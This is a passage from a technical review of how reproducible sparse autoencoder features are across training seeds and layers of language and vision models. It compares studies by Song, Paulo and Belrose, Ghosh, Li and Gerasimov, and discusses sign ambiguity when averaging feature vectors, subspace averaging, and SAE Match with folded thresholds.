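If the TopK codes were non-negative, 16 latents could cover only half of the 32 ends. Two seeds might then learn opposite ends of the same axis, which would count as perfect agreement under PW-MCC. The paper doesn't specify whether the codes in this test were signed or non-negative. Its proof assumes an encoder that picks the coefficients furthest from zero and keeps their signs, but it describes TopK SAEs as typically applying a ReLU before the selection. Signed codes seem more likely given the high score, since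 non-negative TopK SAEs did much worse than signed ones in a similar but far larger test by Nelson and colleagues.

The standard SAEs' score of 0.63 is barely above chance. In eight dimensions, the best of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with a given direction, and one-to-one matching of random directions averages roughly 0.6. Chance scores are also high in a test with 80 latents and 800 true directions in 20 dimensions. The SAEs scored 0.74 against the true directions and 0.62 against each other, but random directions would score about 0.66 and 0.5.

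### Results on language models

For their main experiments, Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens. They used layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and three seeds, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds. For each kind they tried about six sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC.

| SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
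| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and P-Anneal SAEs start with an L1 penalty that gradually becomes closer to a count of active latents. All these scores are far above chance, which is below 0.2 for both models.

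Common features match much more closely across runs than rare ones, which the overall average doesn't show. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the rarest matched pairs, active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent pairs. Song and colleagues reproduced this pattern in synthetic data where some features were much more common than others. When an SAE had too few latents, a disproportionate share of them represented the common features, so different runs learned those features well but differed on the rest.

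Because the average covers every latent, it also falls when an SAE has many latents that rarely or never activate. The standard and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M had more of these than the TopK SAEs, so part of the gap in the table may come from these latents rather than from disagreement about features the SAEs use. The strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried worked best for the standard SAEs on Pythia-160M, so a stronger one might have scored higher.

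One proposed use of PW-MCC is to choose k for a TopK SAE, since choosing by reconstruction error alone always leads to a larger k. In a synthetic test, the learned features matched the true directions best when k was eight, the true number of active directions, and the match fell faster below eight than above it. But the activations had only eight dimensions. Any eight independent directions can reconstruct every such activation, so sparsity cannot identify the true dictionary, and the test is weak evidence about realistic cases.

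Paulo and Belrose reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every run, so only the starting weights differed. They matched latents between runs one-to-one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

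The share of latents with a counterpart rose slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these "orphan" latents had clear meanings, so a single run can miss interpretable features. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner, with a similarity of 0.10, was active on short groups of characters inside longer words.

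### Why 30% and 0.80 don't contradict each other

Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents that pass a threshold, while Song and colleagues report an average similarity, and neither number determines the other. Four pairs with similarities of 0.8 average 0.8, and all of them pass a threshold of 0.7. Similarities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 also average 0.8, but only three pass. If all four were 0.69, the average would still be fairly high, but none would pass.

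Paulo and Belrose's criterion is also stricter because it keeps the sign and requires the encoder vectors to match too. Their SAEs on Llama had eight times as many latents as Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M, and Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs overlap less. They also found that overlap falls as k rises, and Song and colleagues' best setting on Pythia-160M was the smallest k they tried. However, longer training increased overlap, and Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens on Pythia-160M, which would have raised the overlap they measured.

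The two studies differ on which kind of SAE is more stable. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs of ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than between runs of TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were the most stable on both models and standard ReLU SAEs the least. Rarely active latents and the choice of sparsity settings might each explain some of the difference, but no experiment has trained both kinds of SAE on one model and scored them with both measures.

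### Matching encoders as well as decoders

A cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, a loose standard for calling two vectors the same. EleutherAI explained that this threshold separates two groups of latents in the Pythia-160M SAEs. The average similarity was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for a latent, and 0.33 when they chose different partners. Fewer than 1% of the latents with different partners passed the threshold.

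Agreement on the partner is a weaker test than similarity. Ghosh and colleagues measured both in a study of how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and matched each to an SAE of the same kind trained on 500 million.

| SAE | Activations | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
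| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

With 5 million activations, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents had an agreed partner, but only one in 45 closely resembled it. By 25 to 50 million activations, reconstruction was close to its level at 500 million, while the share of close matches was still rising. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well without learning the same features. In this comparison, as in Paulo and Belrose's, ReLU SAEs were more reproducible than a TopK variant.

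The runs in this study probably weren't independent. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index in both SAEs (2782 for one pair, 1507 for the other). Each SAE has more than 16,000 latents, so this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. The pair at 2782 has an average cosine below 0.2, and its descriptions differ: one latent responds to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Latents like these may have the same partner under both matchings only because their vectors still partly reflect the shared starting weights. If so, runs from different seeds would agree less often than the table suggests.

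The amount of data is also hard to separate from the amount of training. The runs used each selected activation once, so with a fixed batch size, a smaller budget means fewer training steps. However, the paper describes the number of steps as fixed.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two latents can have identical decoder vectors but be active on different inputs. Li therefore tested whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its match in another SAE. The experiments used ReLU SAEs trained on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a set of vectors. Each of three settings had five SAEs with different seeds. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and matched every one to a latent in each of the other four by the plain cosine of their decoder vectors, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

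For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the layer's activations, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change δ in its output. Doing the same with the partner gave a change δ′. The output error is

Σ ||δ′ − δ||² / Σ ||δ||²

where the sums run over a set of images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose removal changes the output in the same direction but by half as much has an error of exactly 0.25.

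| Setting | Active latents per token | Both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 76 | 79% | 70% |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed, including 208 of 512 in the first setting. The 0.7 threshold was therefore more reliable for ruling pairs out than for confirming them. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, the best one for the decoder cosine was 0.96.

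The test seems sound. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched latents to an SAE whose decoder vectors had stayed random. When Li reordered and rescaled the latents in copies of each SAE, every pair passed, as it should. In other copies, Li left the decoder vectors in place but moved the encoder vectors to different latents. No pair passed, even though every decoder cosine was exactly 1.

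A cheaper test compares what the two latents add to the layer itself, without running the rest of the network. With decoder vectors of length 1, the error at the layer is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder vectors, and ρ is the cosine of the two latents' coefficients across all inputs. The ratio r is the overall size of the partner's coefficients divided by that of the first latent's. If r = 1, c = 0.96 and ρ = 0.95, the error is about 0.18 and the pair passes. If ρ is 0.8 instead, with r and c unchanged, the error is about 0.46 and the pair fails.

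The formula also handles sign correctly. In the earlier example, a₁ and b₁ have c = −1. With non-negative codes, they are never active together, so ρ = 0. If their coefficients are equally large overall, the error is 2 and the match clearly fails. With signed codes, their coefficients are exact opposites, so ρ = −1, the two minus signs cancel, and the error is 0. Flipping a signed latent reverses the signs of both c and ρ, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a sign before comparing features.

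With a limit of 0.25, the layer error wrongly predicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 results in each setting, while a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines got 57 to 86 wrong. Noise doesn't explain all of the remaining wrong predictions. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45 on a fresh set of images, so the later layers had amplified a small difference.

Li also checked whether the failed latents had split into several latents in the other SAE. Replacing the partner with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE rescued at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs per setting that had a cosine of 0.7 or less. Splitting therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

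Limited training data might explain some of them. Each SAE was trained on only about a million different activations, repeated roughly 80 to 100 times, and Ghosh and colleagues found that close matches became much more common as the data grew. No comparable removal test exists for language models, where SAEs are usually larger and trained on far more data.

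## Choosing signs and averaging features over several runs

Averaging copies of a feature matched across several runs can give a less noisy direction, but the copies can cancel if the method leaves the sign free. For example, the average of v, −v and v is v/3. If n copies of a unit vector have random signs, their average typically has a length of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 runs, even when the runs agree perfectly on the axis.

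Rescaling the average to length 1 doesn't recover the accuracy lost to mismatched signs. Suppose each of the 100 runs gives the true direction plus a random error of length 0.1 at right angles to it, which puts each run about 5.7° off. With matching signs, the true part of the average keeps its length of 1 and the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the average is only 0.6° off. With random signs, the error still shrinks to about 0.01, but the true part also shrinks, to about 0.1, so the average is about 5.7° off, no better than a single run.

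Garber, Shamir and Srebro (2017), in *Communication-efficient Algorithms for Distributed Stochastic Principal Component Analysis*, prove a version of this for principal components. In their setting, each of m machines computes the top principal component of its own sample of n data points. They measure error as 1 minus the squared cosine between the estimate and the true component. If every machine's sign is random, then for some data the average has an expected error on the order of 1/n however many machines take part, which one machine can match alone.

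Unequal lengths also distort an average, because the longest vector counts most. The average of (1, 0) and (6, 8) is (3.5, 4), which is 49° from the first vector and only 4° from the second. Scaling both to length 1 first gives an average of (0.8, 0.4), which points halfway between them.

### Rules for choosing a sign

The simplest rule uses only the vector itself, setting its sign so that the entry with the largest absolute value is positive. The Python library scikit-learn has a function for this called svd_flip, which Kossaifi, Hashemizadeh and Meyer borrowed for their library, TensorLy. Since version 1.5, scikit-learn has set the signs of principal components using the components' entries rather than the transformed data, so that all its algorithms give the same signs. The same analysis can therefore give components with opposite signs in an older version.

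This rule works well when one entry is clearly the largest in magnitude, but badly when two entries of opposite sign are nearly tied for largest. For example, the vectors (0.71, −0.70) and (0.70, −0.71) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. The rule leaves the first unchanged but flips the second to (−0.70, 0.71), which changes the cosine similarity to −0.9999. Near-ties are common in vectors with thousands of entries, so the rule can give opposite signs to vectors from different runs that already matched.

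Dask, another Python library, also has a function called svd_flip, but it puts all the vectors in one arbitrarily chosen half of the space, which amounts to flipping any vector whose inner product with a fixed vector is negative. If the fixed vector is (1, 1), the inner products in the example are 0.01 and −0.01, so this rule also flips one vector of the pair and not the other.

Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, object that such rules ignore what the vector represents. One of their examples is a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries. Every number in it is positive, yet the software they used, MATLAB, returned a first right singular vector whose entries were all negative, pointing away from every country in the table. They propose pointing each singular vector u towards the bulk of the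 data vectors x_j, by computing

s = Σ_j sign(u · x_j) (u · x_j)²

and flipping u if s is negative. Because left and right singular vectors have to flip together, the calculation is done for both, and if the two results conflict, the one with the larger absolute value of s decides. Bro and colleagues corrected this step of their published algorithm in an *Erratum* (2008), so code based on the original article may get it wrong.

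Bro and colleagues tested the rule on 61 fluorescence spectra, resampled 100 times. The correction stopped the first three singular vectors from switching sign between samples. Although they describe the rule as following the majority, squaring the inner products gives large values extra weight. For example, inner products of 1, 1, 1 and −2 give s = 3 − 4 = −1, so the rule flips the vector even though three of the four data points were on its positive side.

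The rule becomes unreliable when s is close to zero, which often happens with centred data (data with the mean subtracted). The inner products of centred data add up to zero, so s is clearly positive or negative only when a few large values of one sign balance many small values of the other. For example, inner products of −1, −1, −1 and 3 give s = 6, but −2, −1, 1 and 2 give s = 0.

Users of independent component analysis (ICA) often use this lopsidedness to choose signs. They compute the skewness of each component's coefficients, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the skewness is negative, they flip the component so that the long tail lies at the positive end. This suits word embeddings because, according to *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), their ICA components almost always have only one interpretable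 end. Large values at that end mean that a property is present, and values near zero or on the other side of it mean that the property is absent.

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied the skewness rule to separately trained embeddings of seven languages. After they matched the axes using translated words, the same meanings appeared in each language, such as first names, or ships and the sea. *Axis Tour* (2024) also uses the rule. The rule doesn't determine a sign when a feature's distribution is symmetric, because the skewness is zero. It is also sensitive to outliers because it cubes deviations from the mean. One value 10 standard deviations below the mean contributes −1,000, while a hundred values 2 standard deviations above it contribute 800 in total.

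Labelled examples avoid these problems if the researcher already knows what the feature should represent. For a sentiment direction, one can choose the sign that gives positive reviews the higher average score. But if the direction barely separates the classes, the choice is close to random. On 100 balanced examples, chance accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% is almost no evidence for either sign. Labels also don't help much with a dictionary of thousands of latents whose meanings nobody knows yet.

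For averaging, the runs only need to agree with one another, whichever end is positive. A researcher can pick one run as a reference and flip every vector that has a negative inner product with the reference vector. Garber and colleagues show that this repairs the average of principal components. If δ is the gap between the two largest variances, the error is then at most on the order of

1/(δ²mn) + 1/(δ⁴n²)

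ignoring logarithms and the scale of the data. The first term falls as machines are added, but the second doesn't. With δ = 1 and n = 1,000, ten machines give terms of 0.0001 and 0.000001, so nearly all the error can still average out. With 10,000 machines the first term is only a tenth of the second, and adding more hardly helps. Garber and colleagues prove that the second term can remain even if every sign agrees with the true component, because the machines' estimates share a small systematic error. SAE runs that differ only in their seed share even more, since they use the same data. Averaging them can remove only the variation that comes from the seed.

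### When no set of flips makes every pair agree

Choosing signs to match a reference run makes each vector agree with the reference, but two of the other vectors may still disagree with each other. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240° have pairwise cosines of −0.5, so the product of the three cosines is −0.125. Each vector appears in two of the cosines, so flipping it changes two signs and leaves the product negative. Three positive cosines would have a positive product, so no combination of flips can make all three pairs agree.

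Using the vector at 0° as the reference flips the other two to 300° and 60°. The average of all three is then (0.67, 0), which points along the reference and is long enough to suggest fair agreement. If the vector at 120° had been the reference, the average would have pointed along that one instead, so its direction depends entirely on which run the researcher picked.

The same can happen when neighbouring vectors are very close. Eighteen vectors at 0°, 10°, 20° and so on up to 170° each lie 10° from the next. The axis at 170° is also only 10° from the axis at 0°, but the cosine between those two vectors is −0.98. Around the loop, seventeen neighbouring pairs therefore have positive cosines and one has a negative cosine. Flipping any vector changes the signs of two of these cosines, so the number of negative ones stays odd and there is always at least one.

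Sign corrections between neighbours can therefore fail even if the data vary smoothly. *VDW-GNNs* (Johnson, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) gives every point in a dataset its own set of singular vectors, and flips them so that their inner products with those of neighbouring points are non-negative. Flips alone can't make all of these inner products non-negative around a loop like the one above.

### Averaging axes instead of vectors

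One can avoid choosing a sign for every run by averaging matrices. For a unit vector v, the matrix vvᵀ has the product of entries i and j of v in row i, column j. It describes the axis and not the direction, since (−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ. The average over n runs is

M = (1/n) Σ v_i v_iᵀ

The top eigenvector of M is the unit vector with the highest average squared cosine similarity to the v_i, and its eigenvalue is that average. An eigenvalue of 1 means all the runs found the same axis.

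Suppose three runs give the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). In the plain average, the first two cancel, leaving (0.27, 0.2), which points along the third. The average of the outer products vvᵀ has rows (0.453, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.547). Its top eigenvalue is 0.98, with eigenvector about (0.67, 0.74), which lies between the two axes and closer to the one that two runs found.

For the vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, M is 0.5 times the identity matrix, so both eigenvalues are 0.5. Every direction in the plane fits the three runs equally well, so there is no common axis to report. The average that used a reference run did not reveal this.

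Interpreting the eigenvalue also requires a chance level. With n runs, the eigenvalue is at least 1/n, because each run's vector has a squared cosine of 1 with itself. Ten random directions in 768 dimensions give a top eigenvalue of about 0.12, whereas ten runs whose pairwise cosines are all 0.7 give (1 + 9 · 0.7)/10 = 0.73.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed estimation of principal eigenspaces*, use this approach for several principal components at once. Each machine sends the matrix V, whose columns are its top K components, and the central machine averages the matrices VVᵀ and takes the top K eigenvectors. Reordering the columns of V, flipping their signs or rotating them among themselves doesn't change VVᵀ, so there is no need to match the components first. Fan and colleagues show that the resulting subspace minimises the total squared distance to the subspaces estimated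 by the individual machines. With enough data on each machine, the method has the same error rate as an analysis of all the data together. *A review of distributed statistical inference* (2023) describes simple averaging of the eigenvectors as invalid and presents this method as an alternative.

This average gives every run equal weight, so one poor run can skew the result. If two runs find the same axis and a third is 45° off, the top eigenvector tilts 13° from their axis. *A Generalized Mean Approach for Distributed-PCA* (2024) criticises the method of Fan and colleagues for this sensitivity and for discarding the eigenvalues that each machine computed. It proposes a different matrix mean that is more robust.

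The top eigenvector has no fixed sign either, so the researcher still has to choose one, using labels or one of the other rules. But the researcher makes this choice once per feature instead of once per run, and a mistake only swaps the names of the two ends, without making the runs cancel.

### Pooling repeated runs of independent component analysis

ICA usually starts from random numbers, so repeated runs on the same data return components in different orders, with different signs and slightly different directions. *Hierarchical Probabilistic Model for Blind Source Separation via Legendre Transformation* (2019) describes six runs of FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, on one dataset, none of which recovered the signal with the correct sign.

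ICASSO, a procedure from the early 2000s often used in brain imaging, runs ICA many times with new starting points, resampled data or both. It then clusters the components from all runs by the absolute value of their correlation, so a component and its sign-flipped copy end up in the same cluster. A reliable component forms a tight cluster with about one member from each run. ICASSO scores each cluster by the average similarity inside it minus the average similarity to components outside it. A cluster with averages of 0.95 and 0.10 would score 0.85.

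ICASSO represents each cluster by the member most similar to all the others. This component comes from a single run, so opposite signs cannot cancel as they can in an average, but it keeps the noise of that run, which averaging would have reduced.

### Combining sparse autoencoders

SAE outputs are the easiest thing to average. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) do this in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* with a method they call naive bagging. They train several SAEs on the same data from different starting weights and average the reconstructions. The order, sign and scale of the latents don't affect a reconstruction, so the latents don't need to be matched. Averaging directions and coefficients separately can give the wrong result. In the earlier example, (3, 4) with coefficient 2 and (−0.6, −0.8) with coefficient −10 both contribute (6, 8). The average direction is (1.2, 1.6) and the average coefficient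 is −4, so their product is (−4.8, −6.4), which points in the opposite direction from (6, 8).

However, averaging the SAEs' outputs doesn't improve any individual feature. The combined model contains every latent of every SAE, so eight SAEs with 16,384 latents each make a dictionary of 131,072 latents, many of them near-duplicates.

When codes are non-negative, a researcher can average the vectors of matched latents into a single latent without flipping any signs, provided that the latents were matched by plain cosine and the match is close. Both the encoder and the decoder vectors then already point the right way. A latent that points the opposite way is a different detector, so it should be left out of the average. Averaging the matrices vvᵀ is a bad idea here because it ignores the difference between v and −v.

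The researcher should also rescale every latent to unit decoder length before averaging. The average of two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 has a length of 0.97, so the averaged decoder vector needs rescaling too. Even then, the averaged latent may not behave like its sources, since Li's removal tests showed that latents with similar vectors can have different effects.

Runs of other methods can also disagree even when signs are fixed. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rebuilds data from parts and requires the parts and their coefficients to be non-negative, so a part's sign can't flip. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *A particle-based variational approach to Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, point out that random restarts still often find different solutions that fit equally well. For instance, the points (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be built from the parts (1, 0) and (0, 1),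 or they can be the parts themselves. Masood and Doshi-Velez keep a weighted collection of whole solutions instead of averaging them into one.

### Latents that share a subspace but not a direction

Some SAE latents differ between seeds in ways that flipping or rescaling cannot fix. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. All the runs used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose plain cosine with it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

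On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents were near one extreme or the other, with 52% stable and 10% unstable. (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what seems to be the same setup.) One-to-one matching gave almost the same sets of matched latents as best-match.

The unstable latents mattered less to the reconstruction and were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for the lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automated descriptions of unstable latents more often concerned spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents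 and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the subspaces that the unstable latents occupy. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents in another SAE almost as well as for those in the first. A linear classifier trained to pick out unstable decoder vectors in one run worked nearly as well on other runs. The individual latents differed between seeds but came from a similar region of the activation space.

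For example, suppose one run produces the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another produces (1, 2, 2)/3, (2, 1, −2)/3 and (2, −2, 1)/3. Both sets are orthonormal bases for the same three-dimensional space. But no cosine between the sets exceeds 0.67 in absolute value, so every latent would fall below the 0.7 threshold. Averaging matched pairs would give directions that appear in neither run. The matrices VVᵀ are identical, however, so the method of Fan and colleagues would show perfect agreement about the subspace.

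Sparsity normally rules out this kind of rotation, but only if the true directions are sufficiently independent. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This fits the uniqueness theorem of Hillar and Sommer, which requires a spark greater than 16 when eight features are active. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3.

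The evidence that the same thing happens in GPT-2 is weaker, because the shared region is large. The unstable latents occupied 59–65% of the 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 80%, as measured by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors fills. Even a random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would contain 59% of an average vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the overlap with a random baseline for the synthetic data, but not for GPT-2. They also say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

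More training didn't remove the problem. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. It was much higher in an early layer of GPT-2 (22% in layer 4) than in a late one (3% in layer 10). The kind of SAE also made a large difference:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
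| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. The ReLU SAEs were by far the most reproducible but had the worst reconstruction. The reproducibility result agrees with the studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Ghosh and colleagues, but contradicts the ranking Song and colleagues reported.

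Checking whether latents are stable across seeds can reveal problems that automated description scores don't show. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many latents received descriptions that scored well, but almost none of those latents were stable across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeated runs to build a better dictionary, without averaging any vectors. They went through the latents of all the SAEs in turn and added each latent to a pool unless its cosine with one already there was 0.7 or more. Because they used the signed cosine, opposite latents stayed separate, as non-negative codes require. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents in the pool that reappeared most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

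The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. On SAEBench it did slightly better at probing (0.673 against 0.656) and automated interpretation (0.850 against 0.818), and slightly worse on the two tests that delete latents (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). Even the brief training made some of the chosen latents less likely to reappear in other runs, which suggests that directions specific to one seed can still help reconstruction.

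## Comparing features across the layers of one model

SAEs trained on two layers of the same model store their latents in unrelated orders, just like SAEs trained with two seeds. Their directions can still be compared, because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. If layer 5 writes (3, 4) into the stream and no later layer changes that part of it, (3, 4) is still there at layer 15, in the same coordinates. The whole activation is usually longer by then, so the same vector makes up a smaller share of it.

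### How activation length grows with depth

The stream grows because layers can only add their outputs to it. If an activation has length 50 and a layer adds an output of length 20 at right angles to it, the new length is √(50² + 20²) ≈ 54. An output that points against the stream can shorten it, but the stream usually grows. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that in an untrained model, layer outputs have the same expected length at every depth, because each layer normalises its input first. During training, later layers can learn larger weights to match the longer stream. The paper found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B.

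The amount of growth varies a lot. Over the layers it analysed, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that activations often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. The first few layers and the last ones may account for much of the difference, because *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that they add much more, relative to the current length of the stream, than the layers in between.

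A contribution of length 5 is 10% as long as an activation of length 50, but only 2.5% as long as one of length 200. This ratio matters because a layer's computation depends far more on the residual stream's direction than on its length (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026).

### SAE Match and folded thresholds

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which pairs the latents of two layers using only the SAEs' weights and tries to account for the difference in scale. It looks for the one-to-one matching π that minimises

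Σ_i ||a_i − b_π(i)||²

where a_i and b_j are the decoder vectors of the two SAEs. Each term of the sum equals

||a_i||² + ||b_π(i)||² − 2 a_i · b_π(i)

The sum of the squared lengths is the same under every matching, so minimising the error means maximising the sum of the inner products. If all decoder vectors have length 1, this is one-to-one matching by cosine similarity. The full method adds similar terms for the encoder vectors and constants.

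Unit-length decoder vectors contain no information about scale. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU, that information is in the thresholds. The average threshold rises and falls with the length of the activations from layer to layer. Balagansky and colleagues therefore "fold" each latent's threshold θ into its weights. They divide its encoder vector and constant by θ and multiply its decoder vector by θ. The threshold becomes 1, and the SAE's output stays the same.

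The folded decoder vector θ · d doesn't depend on how anyone has scaled the latent. Suppose someone multiplies the encoder vector and constant by c > 0. To keep the latent active on the same inputs, the threshold must become cθ, and to keep its contribution the same, the decoder vector must become d/c. The product is then

(cθ) · (d/c) = θ · d

For example, a latent with threshold 0.5 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) has the folded vector (0.3, 0.4). Rescaling by c = 2 gives a threshold of 1 and a decoder vector of (0.3, 0.4), so the folded vector is the same. A JumpReLU latent adds nothing until its value passes θ, so the folded vector θ · d is its contribution at the point where it becomes active. Thresholds are positive, so folding never flips a direction. The folded vector depends on the units of the activations, so both SAEs must use the original units.

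Balagansky and colleagues expected folding to help because it reflects the growth of the activations. But growth that affects every latent equally can't change which decoder vectors match. If every threshold were 2 in one layer and 10 in the other, folding would multiply all the inner products by 20, and the best matching would stay the same.

Folding changes the decoder matching only when thresholds differ within a layer. Suppose latents A and B are in one layer and C and D are in another. A has cosines of 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D, while B has 0.8 with C and 0.6 with D. Without folding, the best matching pairs A with D and B with C, since their cosines total 1.6 and the other pairing's total 1.5. Folding weights each cosine by the product of the two latents' thresholds. If A and C have thresholds of 4 while B and D have thresholds of 1, pairing A with C and B with D gives 16 · 0.9 + 0.6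 = 15, and the other pairing gives 4 · 0.8 + 4 · 0.8 = 6.4. After folding, the matching depends mostly on the latents with high thresholds.

Folding also increases the decoder's influence on the matching and reduces the encoder's. With thresholds of 10 in both layers, it multiplies the decoder's inner products by 100 and divides the encoder's by 100. In a test on layers 19 and 20, matching by decoder vectors alone worked about as well as matching by all the weights, while matching by encoder vectors alone worked poorly. Some of the benefit of folding may therefore come from reducing the encoder's influence.

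### Results on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma Scope SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. Folded matching gave a lower squared error than unfolded matching, but they measured the error between folded weights, which is what folded matching minimises. Two other results are more informative. With folding, a language model that compared the published descriptions of matched latents judged more pairs to have the same meaning, and matched latents were more likely to be active together.

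Almost no matched pairs had the same meaning before about layer 10, but the share rose after that. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame uneven sparsity, since the SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 have about 141, 59 and 125 active latents per token. When they chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active latents, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better. But uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the original SAEs for layers 5 to 9 all have between 68 and 73 active latents and their matches were still poor. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

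In later layers, matched latents kept similar meanings for about five layers. Chaining matches from layer to layer worked adequately over short distances but less well over long ones, as small errors accumulated.

They also tried skipping a layer by computing the code at one layer, reordering it according to the matching, and using the next layer's decoder to estimate the next activation. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions, but that is weak evidence for the matching. Passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked about as well in those layers, and better in the early layers.

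### What squared error and cosine measure

Cosine similarity measures whether two latents write in the same direction. The squared error between folded decoder vectors measures how much their contributions differ just as each latent becomes active. Neither measures how large a contribution is relative to the activation. The table below compares a feature's contribution of (3, 4) at layer 5, where the activation has length 50, with possible contributions at layer 15, where the activation has length 200.

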